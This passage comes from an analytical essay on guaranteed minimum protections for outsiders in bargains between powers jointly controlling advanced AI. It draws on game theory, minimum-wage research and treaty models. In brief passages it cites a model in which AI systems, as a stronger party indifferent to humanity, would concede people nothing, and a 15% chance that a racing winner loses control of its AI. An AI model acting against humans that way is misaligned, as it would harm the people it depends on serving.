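| 99–1 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% |

Forethought suggests that the two powers could spend some of the surplus on things they both value for moral reasons, but doesn't discuss floors. A floor at the limit would be very generous by present standards. At even odds, it would leave each power with 100 units, which is one hundredth of the total but ten times the 10 units each starts with in the example. At 99–1, the weaker side would accept a deal that left it with about 1.1 units, a ninth of what it has now.

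The large numbers depend on logarithmic utility, under which a power with a 90% chance of winning would give up 60% of all future resources to avoid a 10% chance of ending up with 1 unit. Real governments may be less cautious. A smaller floor requires much less caution. At even odds, a floor of 1,000 units reduces each side's share from 5,000 to 4,500, which cuts its utility gain from the deal by less than 3%.

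The limit falls faster as the odds become more lopsided. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 90% to 95%, the highest feasible floor drops by about 2,330 units. If it falls to 85%, the floor rises by about 1,470. When the two changes are equally likely, waiting to see which happens lowers the highest floor available to protected parties by about 430 units on average. These figures assume that the principals can divide what remains after the floor is met as unequally as their odds require, so that the weaker side gives up more to provide the floor.

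### Bold principals leave almost none

With linear utility, the two sides' demands add up to 10,001 units whatever the odds, because one side gains each percentage point that the other loses. That is one unit more than the agreement provides, so the highest feasible floor is zero.

A floor then has to come out of what a race would destroy. Suppose a race has a 15% chance of destroying everything, the figure Roussel and colleagues use for the chance that a racing winner loses control of its system. The two demands together fall from 10,001 to about 8,500. If an agreement removes the risk, about 1,500 units are left for a floor. If it only reduces the risk to 5%, the principals need larger shares to make up for the chance of losing them, and the limit on the floor falls to about 1,050.

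*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to think the loss would be large. It accepts many of the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, including that the winner could take control of everyone else, but argues that a race would still be bad for the likely winner because it would substantially raise the risk of several kinds of catastrophe. The paper allows that a state might be right to race if its opponent were certain to race, but finds that certainty implausible, partly because each state can influence the other's choice.

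If this is correct, even linear principals have something they could give up for a floor. But they will do so only if they believe the argument and agree about the odds. If each side put its own chance of winning at 60%, with the same 15% risk of destruction, together they would demand 102% of the total and no floor would be feasible.

A floor can be fairly high even if only one principal is cautious. At even odds, with no risk of destruction, a linear principal demands about 5,000 units and a logarithmic one 100, so a floor could take about 4,900. At 90–10 odds, the limit is about 5,000 if the leader is the cautious one but only about 1,000 if the laggard is.

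### What a floor can cost each principal

The figures so far concern the total cost of a floor. Aarne and Petrie's condition for a stable agreement can show how much one principal would bear. They don't consider floors, so the results below extend their model and are not their own findings. Let $s$ be the share of a principal's payoff under the agreement that it gives up to provide the floor. The agreement is then worth $1-s$ to it instead of 1, and it keeps to the agreement if

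$$s<1-U(W)\times(1-P(\text{doom}))\times P(W\mid D).$$

With their example values, a win worth 1.5 and a 10% risk of disaster, the limit is $1-1.35\times P(W\mid D)$. A principal with a 50% chance of winning would give up to 32.5% of its payoff, and one with a 70% chance would give up to 5.5%. A principal with an 80% chance would give up nothing, because it would prefer to race even without a floor. The table also shows the effect of changing one assumption.

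| Assumptions | 50% chance of winning | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie's example | 32.5% | 5.5% | nothing |
| Winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5 | 10% | nothing | nothing |
| Risk of disaster is 20% instead of 10% | 40% | 16% | 4% |
| Defeat is worth 0.3 instead of zero | 19% | nothing | nothing |

The last row is probably closer to the truth than the first, which treats defeat as equal to catastrophe. With that correction, a principal with an even chance of winning could still accept a substantial floor, but one with a clear lead could not accept any.

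Better monitoring allows higher floors. Suppose a principal that cheated in secret would have a 70% chance of winning, and inspectors then learn to detect cheating early enough to cut that chance to 50%. In the first row, the floor can now reduce that principal's payoff by up to 32.5%, instead of 5.5%. People who care about C therefore have a reason to care about inspections, even those unrelated to C's welfare.

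An equally shared floor can go only as high as the more confident principal allows. If A's chance of winning is 70% and B's is 30%, A would give up up to 5.5% and B up to 59.5%. The agreement could use B's greater willingness only by requiring B to give up more than A.

### The argument from abundance

Advanced AI might make the economy so large that a generous floor would take only a small share of its output. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a world that could pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year with 5% of its output. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would cost about $300 trillion a year. This is nearly four times world output in 2017, which was $81 trillion, so no agreement between principals could have provided such a floor then.

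For 5% to be enough, output would have to reach about $6,000 trillion, 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on the price adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this takes only about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, but they cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that it could double every year, or even every month, once machines match human intelligence.

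Together with the feasibility condition, these numbers determine how much output must grow before an agreement on the floor is possible. Suppose A and B control the world's output, have linear utility, and believe that a race has a 15% chance of destroying everything. They can then afford a floor that costs up to 15% of output. If output were ten times the 2017 level, the $40,000 income would cost 37% of output, and at least one of them would refuse. At about 25 times the 2017 level, the cost would fall to 15% and an agreement would become possible.

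Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world, whether powerful people are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. They call a small but guaranteed generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. Their example is a planner who mostly wants to please meat eaters but also cares slightly about animals. As the economy grows, this planner will at some point be willing to pay to end factory farming, while a planner who doesn't care about animals at all never will.

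A principal without any such concern is the difficult case. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses what a strong party with linear goals would concede to a weak one it doesn't care about. The strong party is a population of AI systems and the weak one is humanity, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the strong party is instead the people who control it.

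In Mohseni's model, the share the strong party will concede is at most the fraction of its output it would lose without the weak party's cooperation, plus the damage the weak party could do if bargaining failed, measured as a fraction of the strong party's maximum output. If these are 10% and 5%, the strong party will concede at most 15%. Its overall productivity doesn't affect the limit, because doubling the size of the economy doubles both what the strong party can get alone and what it can get by agreement. When the weak party has nothing to withhold and can do no damage, the limit is zero, however rich the strong party becomes. Mohseni accepts that growth makes people cheap to satisfy, but argues that it gives a party that doesn't care about them no reason to satisfy them.

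C has nothing to withhold and can't retaliate, so if A could ignore B, A could ignore C as well. The linear example has 15% to spare because A and B would hurt each other by racing, and C's floor depends on that mutual danger. If the principals would lose nothing by racing, even a floor that takes a tiny share of a huge economy can be impossible to secure.

Both papers leave a role for concern about others but differ on how much is needed. Bostrom and colleagues say a trace is enough, because they have in mind principals whose other wants become less pressing as they grow rich. Mohseni finds that if the strong party's appetite for resources never lessens, the required concern can grow with that party's productivity until it must care about almost nothing except the weak party's welfare. This happens when another unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the strong party relative to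 what it would do for people at the minimum. If technology improves those people's use of resources just as fast, a more moderate concern is enough.

### Floors that growth does not make cheaper

Abundance makes a floor of fixed size easier to accept, but a floor set as a share of total wealth rises as fast as the economy does. Linear principals who would accept a floor of at most 15% will refuse one of 20% whether output is $80 trillion or $6,000 trillion.

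A share of the benefits has advantages over a fixed sum. Bostrom and colleagues themselves argue that developing superintelligence would expose everyone to risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, and that fairness entitles her to a "commensurate portion of the benefits" if it goes well. If the benefits are a thousand times larger than expected, that portion presumably grows too. A fixed income may also buy less over time. Mohseni observes that people need land, food and energy, that technology can reduce those needs only up to a point, and that an AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials. A floor set in land or energy would protect C better than one set in dollars, but its cost would rise with their price.

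Population growth causes a similar problem if the floor applies to each individual. In the example above, a floor that costs 5% of output could grow to 15% before an agreement became impossible, so the protected population could triple. Human populations take a long time to triple, but digital minds (conscious AI systems whose interests might matter morally) could do so almost at once because they can be copied. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) warns that rapid copying could make digital minds' claims to financial support "effectively insatiable".

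Digital minds might also be cheap to support, but this would only delay the problem. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If the cost of a floor fell in proportion, to one 120th of $40,000 per digital mind, the spare 10% of output would cover about 1.8 trillion of them. A population of one million would exceed that number after 21 doublings.

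Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough money to guarantee it a good life. The creator would then pay for the additional floors, so their cost would no longer reduce what A and B have to share. Bostrom and colleagues would also allow some minds to be created without this funding, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

Growth also does little to win agreement to a floor that forbids something a principal wants for its own sake. Suppose the stronger power in Forethought's race wants to impose its religion on C and values this as much as doubling its resources. A floor guaranteeing C freedom of worship uses no resources, but the power will sign only if the agreement gives it twice as many units as before. At 90–10 its demand rises from 3,981 units to 7,962, which leaves only 2,035 for any other protection. At 95–5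 no agreement is possible, because the power would demand more than 12,000 units and there are only 10,000. Multiplying every payoff in the example by a thousand would change nothing, because the power would still want its resources doubled.

Bostrom and colleagues limit their argument to values that meet little objection apart from cost, so it doesn't cover such cases. Forethought warns in *Convergence and Compromise* that a majority might also ban goods it cares little about but a minority values highly. Technology sometimes removes the conflict. A planner who wants to protect animals won't have to forbid meat if people can have meat that doesn't come from animals.

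### Floors that cost nothing, and floors with no margin

Some floors don't reduce the principals' payoffs. A floor of 5 has no effect on A and B in the table, because policy 2, which they would choose anyway, already gives C 5 units. A floor may also benefit the principals enough to offset what they give up. In Mohseni's model, the strong party is fully productive only if the weak party gets enough to sustain its labour and institutions. The strong party therefore has a selfish reason to provide that much while it still depends on that labour and those institutions. If A and B needed C's workers, they would want a floor high enough to keep those workers healthy and trained.

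The principals may also care about C. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* examines goods that many people value for moral reasons but nobody values enough to fund alone. In its main example, each of a million people values a private project a thousand times as much as a shared good. If they all switch their spending to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as one person could pay for, and so ends up a thousand times better off.

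Two principals gain much less from pooling their money. For every unit A contributes to C's floor, B also contributes one, so a floor leaves them no worse off only if each values a unit for C at least half as much as a unit of its own. Weaker concern still reduces their loss. Suppose A and B each value a unit for C at a tenth of a unit for themselves. Walking away becomes slightly more attractive because each now values the 5 units C would get in a race, which raises their combined demand from 65 to 66. But each also values C's floor, so the highest feasible floor rises from 35 units to 42.5. A floor of 40, which was impossible when they cared only about themselves, is now feasible as long as they can divide the remaining units freely.

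Forethought warns that everyone who values such a good would prefer somebody else to pay for it. Governments address this with taxes, and a floor in a binding agreement works similarly by obliging both A and B to contribute. But people who care about others may not give much more when their giving achieves more. The same article notes that people who learn a charity achieves far more per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income.

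At the highest feasible floor, the bargaining set may contain only one agreement. In the original example, that agreement gives A 40 units, B 25 and C 35, and neither state gains by signing. Vazirani wouldn't count this as a feasible bargain, because the definition requires every player to get strictly more than its walk-away payoff.

A small change in expectations can make such an agreement collapse. If the Shenzhen commitments made a race safer and so raised the two states' demands to 44 and 27.5 units, the highest feasible floor would fall from 35 to 28.5. A floor of 30, which previously left 5 units to spare, would then be too high. A floor of 20 would still leave 8.5 units for A and B to share.

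## What happens when a floor is set too high

Suppose C's advocates insist on a floor of 40 units, which is 5 more than A and B can provide. The talks may collapse, or the two states may cut the floor. If there are more than two principals, some may go ahead without the one that objects.

If the talks collapse, A and B race, which leaves C with 5 units on average. That is 30 fewer than the 35 C's advocates could have secured if they hadn't held out for 40.

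If A and B cut the floor, C could still get 35, but nothing requires the states to stop there. On their own, they would choose policy 2, which gives C only 5. Setting the floor too high can therefore lead the states to renegotiate C's share without C. C would be safer if whoever set the original floor had also named a lower one to fall back on.

Going ahead without the holdout requires a third principal. Suppose state D could also build an AI and expects 25 units from doing so. With D as a member, the shared AI would produce 120 units instead of 100. The three states together demand 90, which leaves 30 for C. A floor of 33 is therefore too high if all three take part, but A and B could meet it on their own, since they demand only 65 of their 100 units and leave 35 for C. C does better without D because D demands 25 units and adds only 20.

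That holds only if D's rival system does little harm. If competition from D took 10 units from the shared project, A and B could provide a floor of only 25, and C would have done better with D in the project.

### A wage floor inside a bargain

A minimum wage is also a floor in a bargain, and economists have worked out its effects in detail. *Minimum Wage Effects on Labor Market Outcomes under Search, Matching, and Endogenous Contact Rates* (Flinn, 2006) models workers who look for jobs, meet employers one at a time and negotiate their pay. The negotiation follows the Nash bargaining solution, with the legal minimum as an added constraint. The details below come from an earlier version, *Minimum Wage Effects on Labor Market Outcomes under Search with Bargaining* (Flinn, 2003).

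Let $\theta$ be the value of what a worker would produce in an hour, $r$ what an hour of further job search is worth to the worker, and $\alpha$ the worker's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. An employer that doesn't hire gets nothing. With a minimum wage of $m$, the two sides agree on the wage $w$ that solves

$$\max_{w\ge m}\;(w-r)^{\alpha}\,(\theta-w)^{1-\alpha}.$$

If the minimum is too low to matter, the solution is $w=\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)r$.

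Suppose a worker would produce 10 an hour, values further searching at 5, and has bargaining power of 0.4. The wage is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so the worker gains 2 by taking the job and the employer keeps 3. A minimum of 8 moves 1 from the employer to the worker, and the employer still hires because keeping 2 is better than nothing. A minimum of 11 is more than the worker produces, so the employer doesn't hire and the worker goes back to searching, which is worth 5. The worker gains as the minimum rises from 7 to 10, but loses the job and all the gains from it if the minimum goes above 10.

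The effect of a minimum wage on a job depends on how much the job produces. If searching is still worth 5, a minimum of 8 raises the wage to exactly 8 in jobs that produce between 8 and 12.5. It doesn't change pay in more productive jobs, where workers would have negotiated at least 8 anyway. Jobs that produce between 5 and 8 disappear, although both sides would have accepted them without the law. In the full model, the value of searching also changes, because the jobs a worker can expect to find pay better but are rarer.

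Flinn's results suggest that minimum wages help most where workers have little bargaining power. In one example, a job's output is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. Workers with a bargaining power of 0.3 do best with a minimum wage of 8.02, even though it rules out four in five jobs. For workers with a bargaining power of 0.6, any minimum wage high enough to have an effect makes searching for a job less worthwhile.

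The 2003 paper then estimates the model for Americans aged 16 to 24, using survey data from September 1996, when the federal minimum wage was $4.25. To measure how employers and workers divided what they produced together, Flinn used McDonald's accounts, where pay came to 57.6% of revenue after food and other operating costs. The resulting estimates of bargaining power are between 0.38 and 0.41. The best minimum wage for someone looking for work was $8.46, which would have raised the value of searching by 17% but also the unemployment rate by 46%.

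The published version gives two very different figures for the best minimum wage, depending on how employers respond. Flinn and Mabli (2008), in *On-the-Job Search, Minimum Wages, and Labor Market Outcomes*, report that it is about $8.50 if workers go on meeting employers at the same rate, but only $3.35, below the minimum then in force, if employers react to lower profits by advertising fewer jobs. Both figures give workers' and employers' welfare equal weight. Flinn and Mabli write that statistical tests favoured the higher figure, though Flinn cautions in his abstract that minimum wages had varied too little to make such tests easy.

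A high floor is riskier for C than for these workers, for three reasons. The workers take part in the bargain, whereas C depends on an agreement between others. Flinn estimates that a worker who loses a job offer meets another employer after about three months, so workers can gain from giving up many poor jobs for a few good ones, but C can't find another pair of states. Finally, Flinn's employers get nothing if they refuse, so they accept any wage below what the worker produces, while A can refuse and still expect 40 units.

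### How often employers leave

Minimum wages rarely drive away many employers, at least at the levels that governments have tried. Economists usually measure the effect on jobs as the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in wages. Dube and Zipperer's *Own-Wage Elasticity* (2024) reviews 88 studies. The median estimate among the 72 published in academic journals was −0.13, which means that job losses cancelled about 13% of the earnings that workers stood to gain. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, examined 138 increases in American states between 1979 and 2016 and found that the total number of low-wage jobs hardly changed in the following five years.

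In April 2024 California set a much higher floor, raising the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour, about 77% of the state's median wage. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this had cut employment in the sector by about 3.5% after two years. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) finds that it raised wages by about 7%. Together, these figures imply that job losses cancelled about half the potential gain in workers' total pay. But Dube's estimates of the employment effect are smaller, ranging from a 0.29% fall to a 0.26% rise in employment for each 1% rise in wages, and many are close to zero.

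Dube also found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the increase, which suggests that employers could absorb it partly because they had been paying too little to keep their staff. Such employers can pay more before they start to close.

These results are encouraging for moderate floors, but they can't show what happens above the limit, because legislators choose minimums that they expect most employers to survive. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from floors that left employers something to gain. Exit also does less damage when there are thousands of employers. If one in thirty California restaurants closes, the workers in the others keep their raise, whereas an agreement between two principals ends when either one leaves.

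### Cutting the floor to keep members

Treaty negotiators must often choose between demanding a lot from a few states and demanding less from many. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue for starting with the few. Their model ranks states by how much they want to pollute, from least to most, and members vote on one limit for all members. In a simple version with eleven states and majority voting, the members adopt the limit favoured by the sixth state if all eleven join, but the much stricter limit favoured by the third if only the first five do. The founders can admit the others later, once those states are more willing.

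Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that the result comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. In Gilligan's model, a state proposes a separate limit for each state it invites, and the treaty takes effect if all of them accept. A reluctant state can then join with a looser limit without loosening anyone else's. Excluding it would only lose whatever it was willing to contribute. Gilligan points out that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals left members at different levels of pollution, and that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set a different limit for each.

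The two sides of this dispute correspond to different kinds of floor. A floor that uses up resources fits Gilligan's model, because C needs a certain total, no matter who contributes it. Suppose A and B would take 55 and 45 units of the shared AI's output without a floor. A would rather leave than give up more than 15 units, and B would rather leave than give up more than 20. If they must contribute equally, a floor of 32 takes 16 from each, and A refuses. If A contributes 14 and B contributes 18, both accept, and C gets the full 32.

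A floor that prohibits something leaves less room for this. A ban on the shared AI carrying out mass surveillance of C protects C only if it applies to every principal. Downs and colleagues' warning applies here. A principal that badly wants surveillance can block the ban or force the others to weaken it, unless they leave that principal out or offer it something else in return.

Evidence from real treaties suggests that negotiators may weaken protections more than they have to. *Is there a 'Depth versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* reports that monitoring and enforcement provisions don't appear to keep countries from joining agreements, and that provisions for assistance and dispute settlement attract members. But states may accept strict enforcement of a rule that requires little of them and still refuse one that would burden them heavily.

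In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states mostly obey the treaties they sign, but argue that this is often because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. In the example, A and B would comply perfectly with a floor of 5, and C would gain nothing from it.

An experiment by Güth and van Damme, published in 1998, gives little reason to expect either principal to defend the floor on C's behalf. One player proposed how to divide a sum among three people, a second could accept or reject the proposal for everyone, and the third had no say. Proposers gave the third player very little. The second player used the veto to protect their own share, and the experimenters could not clearly attribute any rejection to the third player's small share. The players were dividing modest sums in a laboratory,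 whereas governments answer to voters who may care about C. Still, the result is a reason to settle C's floor before the bargaining starts, since the bargainers may not add one themselves.

### When the others can go ahead

A group of principals can proceed without a holdout if together they can produce enough to meet their own demands and provide the floor, even after any damage from the holdout's rival project. This means that only principals the group can't do without can veto C's protection.

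Abdelnabi and colleagues built a similar distinction into a negotiation game for language models in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024). Six AI agents bargain over five issues, and each has a secret minimum score below which it should refuse. A deal passes if it satisfies two agents with a veto and at least three of the other four. Agents running on GPT-4 found deals that met this standard considerably more often than deals that satisfied all six. That model is long out of date, so we can't infer much about current systems from its success rates, but the game does show how much easier it is to reach an agreement when one agent without a veto can refuse without blocking it.

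Letting some principals stay out is dangerous because others may follow. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share a resource. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a worked example of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries all benefit when any of them cuts pollution. Each country outside the treaty cuts only as much as suits itself, while members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group.

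| Countries in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Only three countries sign. A fourth would earn 5,600 as a member but 6,200 if it stayed out while the other three kept the treaty. Members can punish a country for leaving only by cutting pollution less themselves, and they do so because a smaller group does best with smaller cuts. When one of four members leaves, it saves 3,000 in costs and loses 2,400 in benefits, half because it cuts less and half because the others do, so it is better off leaving. When one of three leaves, the saving and the loss are both 1,600, so it gains nothing by leaving and the treaty holds.

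Depending on the assumed costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign, but in this family of models a large treaty survives only if it improves little on having no treaty. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that full cooperation can be unsustainable among just three countries on some problems but sustainable among 200 on others.

A shared AI differs from this case in two helpful ways. First, few states could be principals in an AI project, and in the FAO's example both countries sign when there are only two. Second, the members control who uses the AI, so they can deny outsiders much of what they produce. But they can't withhold the safety that comes from having fewer competitors in a race. A state outside the project enjoys that safety without helping to provide C's floor, so it has a reason to stay out if it values safety more than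 access.

The Kyoto Protocol shows what can happen when an important state refuses to join an agreement. Bernauer, in *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, cites the American failure to ratify it as a reminder that governments may negotiate agreements that their legislatures then reject. The principal whose participation constraint matters may therefore be a legislature that wasn't at the talks. American opponents objected that the limits were costly and didn't apply to developing countries such as China. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. People exposed to climate change got the cuts that the members made, but no binding limit on the United States, which was the world's largest emitter when the talks ended.

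### Holdouts from an agreement on superintelligence

The most complete plan for dealing with holdouts in AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence until people can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. It has no welfare floors or jointly owned AI, but its members would also have to work out which refusals they could survive.

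Scher and colleagues argue that the coalition needs both leading powers but can manage without almost any other single state. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to accommodate both powers' strategic interests, but it can use offers of access, and sanctions if those fail, to press smaller states to join.

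The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains in a separate essay why it thinks this would work. American companies design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the chips' finest features. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could keep almost everyone else from producing competitive hardware. Holdouts' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. If a country inside or outside the treaty moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the country's hardware.

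The same essay lists ways holdouts could still do damage. Researchers might move to countries outside the coalition, and companies there could undercut competitors that bear the cost of safety rules. Members that see this happening may regret joining. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, which is why the team wants the coalition to form soon. Reckless states would also gain ground if only the cautious ones slowed down.

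For a shared AI, the plan implies that C's floor can be as high as the indispensable principals will accept. If the United States and China are A and B, neither could safely ignore the other's refusal, so a floor that either rejected would fail. A middle-sized state without its own supply of chips is closer to D, and its objections needn't lower the floor.

If the coalition goes ahead without the holdout, the floor written into its AI still won't protect people whose lives depend mainly on the holdout's system. They may also suffer from the sanctions the coalition uses to pressure their government to join. If some of C's people lived inside D, leaving D out could raise the floor for part of C's population and remove it for the rest.

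### Two refusals in the AI industry

Companies and governments have already walked away from each other's terms for AI, though neither of the following cases involved bargaining over a system they would own together.

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the EU's AI Act, the law it was meant to help companies follow. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

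This resembles going ahead without the holdout, but Meta gained much less by refusing to sign than A would gain by leaving the shared AI. The AI Act applies to companies that sell models in Europe whether or not they sign the code, so Meta still had to meet the law's requirements and gave up only one agreed way of showing that it did. Europeans kept their legal protections but lost any commitments in the code that went further than the law.

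In Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, by contrast, the customer objected to the protections. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

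The two restrictions worked like floors, protecting people who had no part in the contract. The department left rather than accept them from Anthropic. It could leave because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it almost at once. The government also punished Anthropic, which made it riskier for other companies to insist on similar limits.

The people those limits protected may not have lost all protection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. How much that protects people depends on how the contract defines those terms and who can enforce them. A department that rejects one supplier's floor may accept another's if the wording leaves it more freedom, which is closer to lowering the floor than to removing it.

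## Setting a floor when walk-away payoffs are hidden

To avoid setting a floor too high, C's advocates need to know how much A and B would give up. In the examples so far, everyone knows that A can get 40 units by walking away and that B can get 25. In a real negotiation, only A would know its own figure, and it would have a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose A claims that it needs 50. If C's advocates believe this, they will conclude that the highest feasible floor is 25 instead of 35, and A can keep the 10 units that C loses. If they insist on 35, A signs if it was bluffing. But if A really can get 50 alone, it leaves, and C ends up with 5.

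### Why the advocates can't simply ask

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. If both rivals are too confident of winning, their demands may add up to more than there is to share. They could correct this by comparing what they know, but Fearon argues that they don't, because each also wants the best terms it can get and so has a reason to overstate its strength or its willingness to fight.

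He then modelled a state that must decide how much disputed territory to seize without knowing how much a war would hurt its rival. The rival can first announce anything it likes. If the rival loses nothing by making an announcement, the first state ignores it, and the risk of war is the same as if the rival had stayed silent. If an announcement did persuade the first state to seize less, every rival would make it, however reluctant to fight, so it would reveal nothing. Asking A how high a floor it would accept fails in the same way, because A would name the lowest figure that C's advocates might believe.

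Even a sincere warning may therefore have no effect. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. German leaders had expected such talk whether or not Russia meant to fight. Their foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A strong state may also be unable to prove its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia was confident of winning, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia did about the Japanese army's recent progress and about Russian weaknesses in the region. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said so, and revealing the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI project whose advantage is a secret training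 method would have the same problem, since it could hardly prove that the method worked without helping rivals copy it.

Better information would not remove every obstacle. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and puts more weight on his other explanation for war, which is that states can't commit to keeping a deal.

### A theorem about buyers and sellers

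Could a cleverer negotiating procedure get both sides to tell the truth? Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, answered this for one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Their theorem has these conditions:

- each side knows what the object is worth to itself and treats the other's valuation as a random draw, independent of its own;
- each valuation could fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap;
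- both sides are risk-neutral and can pay each other in money;
- either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose;
- no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, because the procedure must also make honesty worthwhile for both sides. A seller who values the object at 20 could claim to value it at 50 and often get a higher price, so the procedure has to let the seller gain at least as much by telling the truth. The same applies to the buyer. If both valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an efficient procedure must give the two sides a combined gain of 33.3 on average. Trade creates only 16.7, so an outsider would have to supply the difference.

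Without that subsidy, some worthwhile trades fail. In one simple procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 40 asks for 51.7 and a buyer who values it at 60 offers 48.3, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 50. Trade happens only when the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. This rules out 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones and account for 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure achieves larger gains on average in this example.

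Bargaining over a shared AI involves both forces in the theorem, the incentive to exaggerate and the right to refuse. Other conditions of the theorem fit less well. Principals can divide an AI's output, and the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the result can fail for goods traded in continuous quantities. The theorem also assumes risk neutrality, and cautious governments aren't risk-neutral. Finally, a principal mainly hides how well it would do without a deal, whereas the theorem's buyer and seller hide how much they value the object.

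*Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (Compte and Jehiel, 2009) comes closer to the problem of setting floors. Its bargainers know how much there is to divide but not each other's outside options, and each can veto the result. Compte and Jehiel find that, without a subsidy, some inefficiency is inevitable when private information is sufficiently dispersed, even if the outside options are correlated. For C, inefficiency would mean that A and B sometimes fail to agree on a floor that would have left both at least as well off as walking away.

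This can't be true of every floor, because a low enough one leaves room for even the largest demands. If A's walk-away payoff is between 30 and 50 and B's is between 20 and 30, an agreement that gives A 50, B 30 and C 20 will satisfy both states whatever their true payoffs are. Neither gains by lying, since the terms don't depend on what it says. But if the true payoffs are 40 and 25, C gets 15 units less than it could have.

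How much C loses depends on what the principals are hiding. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, by Fey and Ramsay, shows that two states that know their odds of winning but hide their costs of fighting can always avoid war by dividing the prize according to the odds. Peace is harder to guarantee when states hide their strength. Suppose that each state, at its strongest, would expect to win 70% of the time against a typical opponent. An agreement that is sure to succeed must satisfy both states even when both are at their strongest, and their expected shares then add up to 140% of the prize. Such an agreement is possible only if fighting would cost the two states a combined 40% of the prize or more.

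A floor raises this requirement further. If the principals would lose half of what is at stake in a race, the highest floor they are sure to accept is 10%. If they could share their secrets and agree on the odds, that floor would be 50%.

### The best floor for an advocate who has to guess

C's advocate may prefer to ask for more than the safe amount and accept some risk of refusal. To keep the calculation simple, suppose there is one principal whose agreement is in doubt, and call the highest floor it would accept its tolerance. The advocate knows only how likely each level of tolerance is. It names a floor $f$, which the principal accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves C with its no-deal welfare $n$. If $G(f)$ is the probability that the principal's tolerance is below $f$, C can expect

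$$W(f)=f\,[1-G(f)]+n\,G(f).$$

Raising the floor by one unit gains C one unit if the principal still accepts. If the extra unit drives the principal away, C loses the whole difference between the floor and its no-deal welfare. The best floor balances the two:

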